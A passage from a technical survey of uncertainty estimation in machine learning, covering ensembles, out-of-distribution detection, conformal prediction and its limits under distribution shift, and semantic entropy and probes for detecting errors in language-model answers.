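Disagreement also equals the amount by which averaging the networks' predictions improves on their average Brier score. In the example above, if the right answer is "yes", the two networks score 0.02 and 1.62 (adding the squared errors for "yes" and "no"), for an average of 0.82. The averaged prediction scores 0.50, which is 0.32 better. Abe and colleagues compared this gain with the gain from using one larger network. An ensemble of four networks and a single wide network had nearly the same Brier score, and they improved on a small network for mostly the same images. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set.

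They then tested whether ensembles lose less accuracy under shift than single networks do. Across more than 200 single models, accuracy on familiar images predicted accuracy on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend, including those that mixed architectures.

Ovadia and colleagues had seemed to rule out this explanation when they doubled the number of filters in a network and found no improvement under medium or strong corruption. The two results are compatible because Abe and colleagues chose single networks that matched the ensemble's performance, and a network with twice as many filters may not perform that well. Abe and colleagues accept that a suitable large network can be hard to find and that an ensemble is a reliable way to improve a model. Their shifted images belonged to the same classes as the training images, so the findings are weaker evidence about entirely foreign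 inputs, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier, where Fort and colleagues found large disagreement.

### Disagreement in larger networks

If one large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones, an ensemble of large networks should behave like an ensemble of ensembles. Kirsch (2024) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that this can make epistemic uncertainty appear to vanish.

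Suppose each small network assigns "yes" a probability of either 90% or 10%, with equal odds. The mutual information between the answer and the choice of network is 0.53 bits. If the networks are put into groups of 16 and each group's average is treated as a single prediction, the averages cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points instead of 40. The mutual information between the answer and the choice of group is then only about 0.03 bits. The small networks still disagree as much as before, but most of the disagreement is now within the groups, so comparing group averages misses it.

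Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and measured how much the groups disagreed on SVHN images. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, this disagreement shrank and became less reliable for detecting those images. The drop in detection performance was modest, but Kirsch notes that it was as large as the gap between the best published methods and simple baselines.

More speculatively, a single wide network may act like an average of many small networks, because its layers add up signals from many units. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST and made the networks progressively wider. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the networks disagreed less on both digits and unfamiliar images. Christensen and colleagues likewise found that the epistemic share of uncertainty declined as networks grew. In a parallel theoretical result, infinitely wide networks trained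 under certain conditions all learn the same function regardless of their starting weights.

To remedy this, Kirsch proposes extracting an ensemble from the large network. The procedure learns ten masks, each of which switches off some of the network's weights, and makes them differ as much as possible while still fitting the training data. On MNIST, ten sub-networks extracted from one wide network disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. For large image classifiers, Kirsch used a quicker method. These models normally average their features over the whole image before choosing a label. Kirsch removed that step and treated the predictions from different parts of the image as the members of an ensemble.

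Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising. For one family of classifiers, the extracted ensembles were better at deciding which images to reject, but their calibration was worse. The ten MNIST sub-networks were also worse at detecting foreign images than the original wide network's softmax entropy. Successful extraction shows that a large network contains varied sub-networks, but it doesn't prove that averaging among them causes the decline in disagreement. Lower disagreement also doesn't always mean worse detection, since the wider ensembles were slightly better at recognising foreign images on MNIST. Developers should therefore not compare raw disagreement across models of different sizes or reuse a small model's alarm threshold for a large one.

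### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with one network

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input is unlike the training data. The baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, flags an input when the network's highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. It needs no extra training, but it does not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones.

The softmax also ignores the overall level of the raw scores, even though low scores for all ten digits could indicate that the image contains no digit. Gillis and Trappenberg list several alternatives that use more of the network's output. One of them, the energy score, is based on

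$$\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where $z_j$ are the raw scores. For the blot in the zip-code example, this is log 65.3, or about 4.2. After subtracting 100 from every score it is about −95.8, so the two cases are now easy to tell apart. This helps only if unfamiliar inputs really do produce low scores, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 envelopes in 10,000 have a blot instead of a digit, and a detector catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It raises about 509 alarms, of which 9 are real. Performance can also vary between training runs. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that networks with different random starts can all fit the training data well but differ widely in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

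Distance-aware methods try to measure unfamiliarity directly. They compare an input's features, the numbers that the network computes just before its output, with the features of the training data. This fails if the network gives a bug the same features as an "8". Spectral normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) therefore limits how much each layer can stretch or squeeze the differences between inputs. Many image networks consist of blocks that compute $x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most $c$ times the change in its input, with $c$ below 1, then

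$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x+g(x)) - (x'+g(x')) \rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

so a block can't map two different inputs to the same features. SNGP then replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The guarantee weakens with depth. With $c = 0.5$, ten blocks could in the worst case shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size. Distance between images is also an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity, since moving a digit a few pixels changes many pixel values but not its meaning.

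Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses a similar restriction and fits a normal distribution to the training features of each class. If an input's features have low density under all of them, DDU assigns it high epistemic uncertainty. It measures aleatoric uncertainty with softmax entropy, so it can distinguish an unfamiliar input, such as a bug, from an ambiguous scrawl.

SNGP and DDU need only one forward pass through one network. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU and its close relatives as good as deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and SNGP as equally good or slightly worse. They also note that the reliability of such methods depends on the architecture and the details of training. A developer who can run only one network has good reason to try these methods, but should test them on the kinds of unfamiliar input the system is likely to receive.

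### Why low probability is not the same as unfamiliar

A more direct approach is to train a generative model, which learns the probability distribution of the inputs themselves, and flag any input it assigns a low probability density. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that this can fail badly. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles assigned higher density to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

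A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in the training data each number independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of an image $x$ is then a constant minus $\lVert x \rVert^2/2$. A typical training image has $\lVert x \rVert^2 \approx 3{,}072$. A flatter image whose values have half the standard deviation has $\lVert x \rVert^2 \approx 768$, so its log density is higher by about 1,152. A uniform image at the average colour has the highest density, although a random draw would almost never produce one. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed much of the effect to house-number images having a similar average colour to CIFAR-10 images but less variation.

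A detector could also flag unusually high densities. In this example it would catch the flatter image, because $\lVert x \rVert^2$ rarely differs from 3,072 by more than about 200. It would still miss a foreign image with a typical density.

In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection can't be learned in general, meaning that no algorithm trained only on familiar data is guaranteed to approach the performance of the best available detector whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose smudged eights make up 1% of familiar inputs, and half of all inputs in use come from an unfamiliar source. The best policy is to flag every smudged eight if that source produces nothing else, but to accept them if it hardly ever produces them. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing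 between the policies.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, including some in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. The theorem therefore allows detectors that work well in a particular setting, but it rules out one that works for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. A benchmark result covers only the kinds that the benchmark includes.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

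A digit classifier is trained on a known set of images, and a letter is clearly outside that set. The boundary is much less clear for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Outside researchers usually cannot search the training data, which are so extensive that they contain something similar to almost any input.

Similarity to the training data also has several meanings, which can conflict. A question about last week's election may closely resemble thousands of questions in the training data, even though the data was collected before the election and cannot contain the answer. A random string of letters has probably never appeared in the data, but a model may still count its vowels easily. A detector that looks for unusual text would flag the string and pass the question that the model can't answer. Even if a question appears word for word in the training data, the answer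 given there may be false.

Standard benchmarks have the same problem. Gillis and Trappenberg report that features from large pretrained models greatly improve the detection of foreign classes that resemble the familiar ones. Some of that improvement may come from pretraining data that included those classes. In that case, the inputs are outside the narrow task, such as sorting ten kinds of picture, but are not new to the model. A developer who wants an alarm for unfamiliar inputs therefore has to specify whether "unfamiliar" refers to the wording, the subject, the date, the task or the knowledge needed for a correct answer.

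## Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction converts a model's uncertainty score into a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. This rate is called the coverage. Softmax probabilities, ensembles and Bayesian approximations all produce such scores, but none of them guarantees how often the model will be wrong. Conformal prediction works with any model, even an inaccurate one. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing the method in the 1990s.

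The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe for practitioners. It has five steps:

1. Train a model as usual, and set aside $n$ labelled examples that it has never seen (the calibration set).
2. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when the answer $y$ fits the model's output for the input $x$ badly. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability that the model gives to $y$.
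3. Compute the score of the correct answer for each calibration example.
4. Choose an error rate $\alpha$ and take the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new input, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the developer of the zip-code reader sets aside nine images and accepts an error rate of 20%. The nine scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. Since 0.8 × 10 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. The reader therefore outputs every digit with a probability of at least 30%:

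| Image | Most probable digits | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| A clear "8" | "8" at 97% | {8} |
| An ambiguous scrawl | "3" at 50%, "8" at 45% | {3, 8} |
| A very faint digit | none above 25% | empty |
| A squashed bug | "8" at 84% | {8} |

A larger set means more uncertainty. Developers often add the most probable answer to an empty set, which can only increase coverage.

With nine calibration examples and a 95% coverage target, the threshold should be the tenth smallest of nine scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is set to infinity and every prediction set contains all ten digits. A finite threshold at this target requires at least 19 calibration examples.

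If the model predicts a quantity, the score can be the size of its error. With a threshold of 3 degrees, every temperature forecast becomes a range of plus or minus 3 degrees, whether the day is easy or hard to forecast. Dividing the error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty makes the range wider on hard days. That estimate can come from an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, so conformal prediction complements those methods.

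### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs one assumption about the data, exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ as exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution:

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_m) \stackrel{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(m)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma$$

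Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although each card affects which cards can come next. Boston's daily temperatures from January to June are not exchangeable, because the later ones tend to be higher.

Assume that the $n$ calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable. The developer fixed the model and the score before looking at any of them, so their $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the $k$-th smallest calibration score, which is the same as being among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. Therefore

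$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{the set contains the true answer}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \;<\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives this argument in full. For nine scores and a 20% error rate, the bounds on coverage are 80% and 90%, and the exact coverage is 8/10, or 80%. Coverage exceeds the target only when the formula rounds up. With a 15% error rate, for example, the formula rounds 8.5 up to 9, which gives 90% coverage. If scores are tied, the lower bound still holds but the upper one may not.

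The guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it would hold even if the scores were random noise, but the sets would then be large random collections of answers. A better model or a better score makes the sets smaller. The calibration examples have to be new to the model because it usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so a threshold based on training examples would be too low.

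The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Once the developer has drawn nine images, the reader's true coverage is a fixed number that may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage across calibration sets. For continuous scores in this example, it is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so about one developer in five would end up with true coverage below 70%. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

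### Coverage for this patient

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over everyone, but a patient who is given a predicted range wants it to be reliable for people with their own age, symptoms and history. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is exactly 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

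The stronger property is conditional coverage, which requires

$$\mathbb{P}\left(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for essentially every input $x$, where $C(X)$ is the prediction set. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that no method can provide this in a useful form without further assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, the calibration set almost certainly contains no patient with exactly these measurements. Nothing in the data then rules out that outcomes for this patient differ sharply from outcomes for similar patients, so a method that promises coverage has to allow for nearly anything.

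Vovk's theorem implies that when the prediction is a quantity, the range is infinitely long with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For classification, each possible answer must be in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the input. At a 20% error rate, the digit reader would have to output eight of the ten digits on average. A program that ignored the image and included each digit with probability 80% would do equally well. The theorem does not apply to inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly, because the calibration set can then contain enough copies of them.

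Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members. But 99.5% ranges can be much wider than 95% ranges, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude one.

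Conformal prediction can still guarantee coverage for groups named in advance. Vovk does this by computing a separate threshold for each group from that group's own calibration examples. In the two-group population, this would raise group B's coverage from zero to at least 90%. Each group needs enough calibration examples, and, as with multicalibration, the guarantee covers only the groups named in advance.

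### The objection from distribution shift

Conformal prediction's key assumption is exchangeability, which means that new cases arise in the same way as the calibration cases. Rudner and Toner argue that this assumption does not hold in any of the examples they consider where models are prone to fail and better uncertainty estimates would help. They add that the violation is often impossible to detect. The squashed bug in the table, for example, did not come from the process that produced the nine calibration images, yet the reader outputs {8}, exactly as it does for a clear "8".

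This is a strong objection to treating the coverage figure as a safety guarantee. The method is still useful, because models also make mistakes on ordinary data, and a hospital whose patients and equipment change little can reasonably use the guarantee for those mistakes. Researchers have also extended conformal prediction to several kinds of distribution shift.

#### Reweighting the calibration data

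Tibshirani and colleagues deal with covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and answers does not. Their method, weighted conformal prediction, gives each calibration score a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{how common inputs like } x \text{ are in use}}{\text{how common they are in the calibration data}}$$

and takes the threshold from the weighted scores. The new input also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinite.

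Suppose the two highest of the nine digit scores came from smudged images, and the ratio of smudged to clear images is three times as high in use as in the calibration data. The seven clear images each get a weight of 1, and the two smudged images each get a weight of 3. If the new image is also smudged, the total weight is 7 + 6 + 3 = 16. The eight lowest scores account for 10/16 of the total, or 63%, and all nine account for 13/16, or 81%. The threshold for 80% coverage therefore moves from the eighth score to the ninth, and the reader outputs every digit with a probability of at least 10%.

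Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data and a 90% coverage target. Ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% when they resampled the test inputs to create one. Weighting with the true weights restored coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs gave 91.0%.

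*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes the method as the standard tool for covariate shift. It requires accurate weights, and estimating them usually takes a large sample of unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Weighting also reduces the effective number of examples. By a common rule of thumb, the nine weighted digit scores carry about as much information as seven unweighted ones.

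The hardest condition to meet is that the calibration data must cover every kind of input that occurs in use, as *KMM-CP* (2026) notes. If the San Francisco car's calibration data contain no examples of snow, no finite weight can correct for their absence.

#### Adjusting the threshold over time

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate after every prediction:

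$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to set the threshold at step $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set at step $t$ missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and the paper's step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

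The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these changes. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ never drifts far outside the range from 0 to 1. The sum of the changes is therefore bounded, which implies that after $T$ predictions

$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha \right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

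With a starting rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 181/T. The miss rate could therefore be as high as 28% after 1,000 predictions and just under 12% after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They plotted four for which a fixed error rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, whose volatility it did not cover during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept coverage over two-year periods close to 90% and performed well on all 12 stocks.

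This approach suits forecasting, where the true answer arrives soon after the prediction. It is much less suitable when the answer arrives late or never, or when the first miss is the accident the system was supposed to prevent. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the whole stream. For example, a forecaster could achieve 90% average coverage by giving an infinite range on nine days out of every ten and an empty range on the tenth.

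#### Limiting the loss of coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask how much coverage a given departure from exchangeability can cost. They give each calibration example a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and prove that

$$\text{loss of coverage} \le \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

where $d_i$ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes when example $i$ and the new example swap places. It is zero if the data are exchangeable. If the examples are independent, $d_i$ is at most twice the total variation distance (the probability that would have to move) between the distributions that the two examples came from.

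With equal weights, a distance of 0.05 between old and new data lowers coverage by at most about 10 percentage points, so a 90% target still gives roughly 80% coverage or better. At a distance of 0.5, the bound on this drop is about 75 points, which is too weak to be useful. When data drift gradually, giving more weight to recent examples tightens the bound. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to the target.

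The bound is informative only if the shift is small, and a developer cannot measure the shift without data from the new conditions, so the objection still applies to sudden, unexpected changes.

### Controlling other kinds of error

Coverage measures how often prediction sets miss the true answer, regardless of how serious each miss is. A doctor who uses a program to outline tumours cares how much of each tumour it misses, and conformal risk control can limit the expected size of such a loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues list conformal risk control as an extension of basic conformal prediction.

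Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the program more cautious, for example by drawing larger outlines. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration scan $i$, here the share of the tumour left outside the outline. The loss must never rise as $\lambda$ rises, and must never exceed some maximum $B$, which is 1 in this case. The developer picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

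The $B$ stands in for the unknown loss on the next scan. If the developer knew that loss and used it instead of $B$ to choose $\lambda$, the average loss over all $n+1$ scans would be at most $\alpha$, and by exchangeability so would the expected loss on the next scan. The actual loss is never more than $B$, so using $B$ gives a choice of $\lambda$ that is at least as cautious.

With nine scans and a 20% target, the nine losses can add up to at most 1, an average of 11%. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule allows one miss in nine, so the threshold is again the eighth smallest score. Risk control lets a developer limit more kinds of error, but it still assumes exchangeability.

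#### Removing unsupported claims

Prediction sets are hard to use for long answers, such as a scientist's biography, because there are too many acceptable versions to list. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto applied conformal prediction to such answers from language models by removing unsupported claims until the answers met a factuality target.

A developer could use nine calibration questions to set a confidence threshold for deleting claims from a language model's answers. The model answers each question, and the developer splits the answers into claims and assigns each claim a confidence. People then check the claims and record, for each answer, the highest confidence of any false claim (zero if there are none). Suppose the nine values are 0, 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90. For an 80% target, the threshold is again the eighth value, 0.60, and the system deletes every claim at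 or below it. A new answer whose four claims have confidences of 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30 keeps only the first two. By the same rank argument, at least 80% of the shortened answers will contain no false claims.

An answer with every claim deleted counts as a success, so a system with poor confidence scores can meet the target by deleting most of its claims. "False" means judged false by the people who checked the calibration answers. The 80% is an average over questions, so results could be much worse for obscure subjects. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this last problem with a method that learns to adjust the scores for each prompt. The method keeps the average guarantee and improves coverage across different kinds of prompt.

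### Robots and agents that ask for help

A system can also use the size of a prediction set to decide when to ask a person for help. In KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, a robot asks for help when more than one plan remains in the set. Suppose someone asks a robot for "the cup" when there are two cups on the table, and the robot's language model gives the plan for fetching each cup a probability of 45%. With a 30% cut-off, both plans remain in the set, so the robot asks which cup the person wants.

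If the person always picks the right plan when it is in the set, the robot and the person together choose correctly at least as often as the coverage target requires. The robot can be less reliable when it acts alone. Suppose one plan remains in 50 of 100 tasks and is right in 42 of them, while several plans remain in the other 50 and include the right one in 48. Coverage is 90%, but the robot is wrong in 16% of the tasks in which it acts alone. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal this difference.

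Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to groups of language models that debate a question. The system acts if the prediction set contains exactly one answer and otherwise refers the question to a person. Hu and Su (2026) report in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that this rule intercepted 81.9% of the cases in which the models agreed on a wrong answer.

Hu and Su then tested what happens when a developer calibrates models on answers they give alone but uses them in a group. They gave four open-weight models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a coverage target of 90%. When the models also saw messages in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%. Combining the four models' predictions did not prevent the drop. On questions where the combined confidence in the right answer had been barely high enough to include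 it in the prediction set, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. A system that acts without asking anyone when the set contains only one answer can therefore act on the group's mistake.

Weighting the questions does not solve this problem, because the models' scores have changed but the questions have not. For the standard proof to apply, the calibration examples would have to include messages from other agents like those the models see in use, so the developer would need to know in advance how often the other agents are unanimously wrong.

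Many uncertainty methods assume independent data from one distribution. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this assumption generally fails for agents, whose later steps depend on their earlier ones. Even if a 90% guarantee held at every step, it would not guarantee any coverage for a ten-step task as a whole, because ten error rates of 10% can add up to 100%. To guarantee 95% coverage across all ten steps, a developer could aim for 99.5% at each step, which requires at least 199 calibration examples and usually produces larger prediction sets.

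Another option is to treat each complete task as a single calibration example and give it the score of its worst step. The steps within a task can then depend on each other in any way. The tasks must still be exchangeable, and the agent must work the same way during calibration as in use.

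## Measuring uncertainty in language model answers

A conformal filter that deletes a language model's doubtful claims needs a confidence score for each claim, and the worse the score, the more true claims it deletes. Scores designed for classifiers don't carry over directly. As Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a language model has no fixed list of answers, and it computes a new predictive distribution for every token. Researchers have tried several replacements, which need different degrees of access to the model:

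| Signal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities from one run |
| Agreement between repeated samples | Several answers, text only |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a tool that compares their meanings |
| Probe | The model's internal activations and, usually, answers already marked right or wrong |

The choice of method often depends on access to the model. In *UQLM*, a software toolkit for scoring uncertainty, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note that text-only methods work with any chat model, while probability-based methods need a provider that releases token probabilities.

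### Why token probabilities mislead

Because a model splits its probability among wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", the probability of a whole answer reflects doubt about the wording as well as doubt about the fact. Length adds another distortion. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 3-token answer has a probability of 73% and a 20-token answer 12%. Developers often correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities of the $N$ tokens instead of adding them up:

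$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $x$ is the question. But the average can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose a ten-token sentence has nine tokens at 99% probability and a city name, also one token, at 30%. The probability of the whole sentence is 27%, but the average corresponds to 88% per token, which looks reassuring.

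### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes the doubt about wording. The software samples several answers to the same question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. Suppose ten samples come out like this:

| Answer | Times sampled |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 4 |
| "It's Paris" | 3 |
| "France's capital is Paris" | 2 |
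| "Lyon" | 1 |

Over the four strings, the entropy is

$$-(0.4\log_2 0.4 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.85 \text{ bits}$$

Over the two meanings it is

$$-(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

If the four strings had named four different cities, the entropy over strings would still be 1.85 bits, and the semantic entropy would equal it.

The grouping step relies on entailment, putting two answers together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model usually makes this judgment, and it can be too strict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples said "1 October 1998" and others "1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so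 the software put them in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If the model says "Lyon" 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that "Lyon" appears in none of the ten samples, in which case the measured entropy is zero. Liang and colleagues cite a 2026 result that the usual estimators of semantic entropy are biased downward.

### The 2024 study in *Nature*

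Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right protein variant on one run and a similar-sounding wrong one on the next.

They tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school arithmetic. They used 400 test questions from each dataset and withheld the reference passages that come with some datasets, because the models made too few mistakes with them. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute entropy and one more at a low temperature, which they marked as right or wrong. The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

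| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), the model's own true-or-false verdict on its answer | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

With an AUROC of 0.79, semantic entropy ranks a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order about one time in five. But its advantage was consistent across model families and sizes, with average AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81, and a version that only counts answers and ignores token probabilities did about as well. Semantic entropy also needs no training, whereas the probe got worse when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

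Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations make up a large part of the models' errors, because the probe did worse than semantic entropy even though it can in principle detect other kinds of error too. That inference depends on how good the probe was, and it was a plain logistic regression trained on 400 questions per dataset.

They extended the method to longer text by testing it on biographies of 21 little-known people, written by GPT-4. The software split the biographies into 150 factual claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and each claim's score was the average entropy across its questions. The method again had a higher AUROC than the baselines, although P(True) did slightly better when users rejected more than the least certain 20% of claims.

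### Scoring the question or the answer

Semantic entropy is computed per question, so every answer to that question gets the same score. In the Paris example, a user who receives "Lyon" sees the same low entropy, 0.47 bits, as a user who receives "Paris". A simple alternative is to score each answer by the share of samples that agree with it, which gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%.

Semantic density (2024) measures how close a given answer is to the model's other sampled answers. The distance between two answers is the probability that they contradict each other plus half the probability that they are unrelated. This scale is graded, so a full date and a bare year count as partly agreeing. Researchers class the method as a hybrid because it also weights samples by their token probabilities.

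Two other graded measures, Deg and EigV, describe the whole set of samples. Deg is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. EigV is computed from the eigenvalues of a matrix of the similarities and works like a count of distinct meanings, except that it can be fractional. In the Paris example, if answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, Deg is 0.18 and EigV is 2.

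All these methods multiply the computation needed for an answer by the number of samples. *Decoding Memories* (2025) reports generating the samples up to three times faster by exploiting the redundancy between them, with no loss in detection.

### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden state whether the model's answer is right. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the final layer converts into token scores. A probe needs only one run of the model, but someone first has to mark a set of training answers as right or wrong.

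A model's hidden state may contain information about its uncertainty that its outputs lack. Liang and colleagues point out that the hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine the distribution over meanings. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. For instance, the softmax discards the overall level of the scores.

The loss was small in practice. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether answers to TriviaQA questions were right, at first using only features of 20 samples grouped by meaning. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant, these features gave an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and adding the hidden state raised it to 0.908. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the three figures were 0.882, 0.894 and 0.899, and the gain was almost zero on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. These numbers are higher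 than those in the *Nature* study partly because every classifier had learned from marked answers. The hidden state helped most with confident errors, which users are least likely to catch.

Training a semantic entropy probe does not require answers marked as correct or incorrect. A developer computes semantic entropy for a set of questions and trains the probe to predict it from the model's hidden state. Once trained, the probe approximates the entropy without repeated sampling, though it presumably misses mostly the same errors as semantic entropy itself.

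### Which methods lead

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) compared 21 methods of measuring uncertainty on trivia, school mathematics and programming problems. For direct answers, Deg and EigV ranked highest overall, followed by sequence probability and then methods that ask the model to judge itself. The ranking averages seven metrics, including three related to calibration, so a method can rank lower because of a fault that recalibration would fix. It also covers only models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

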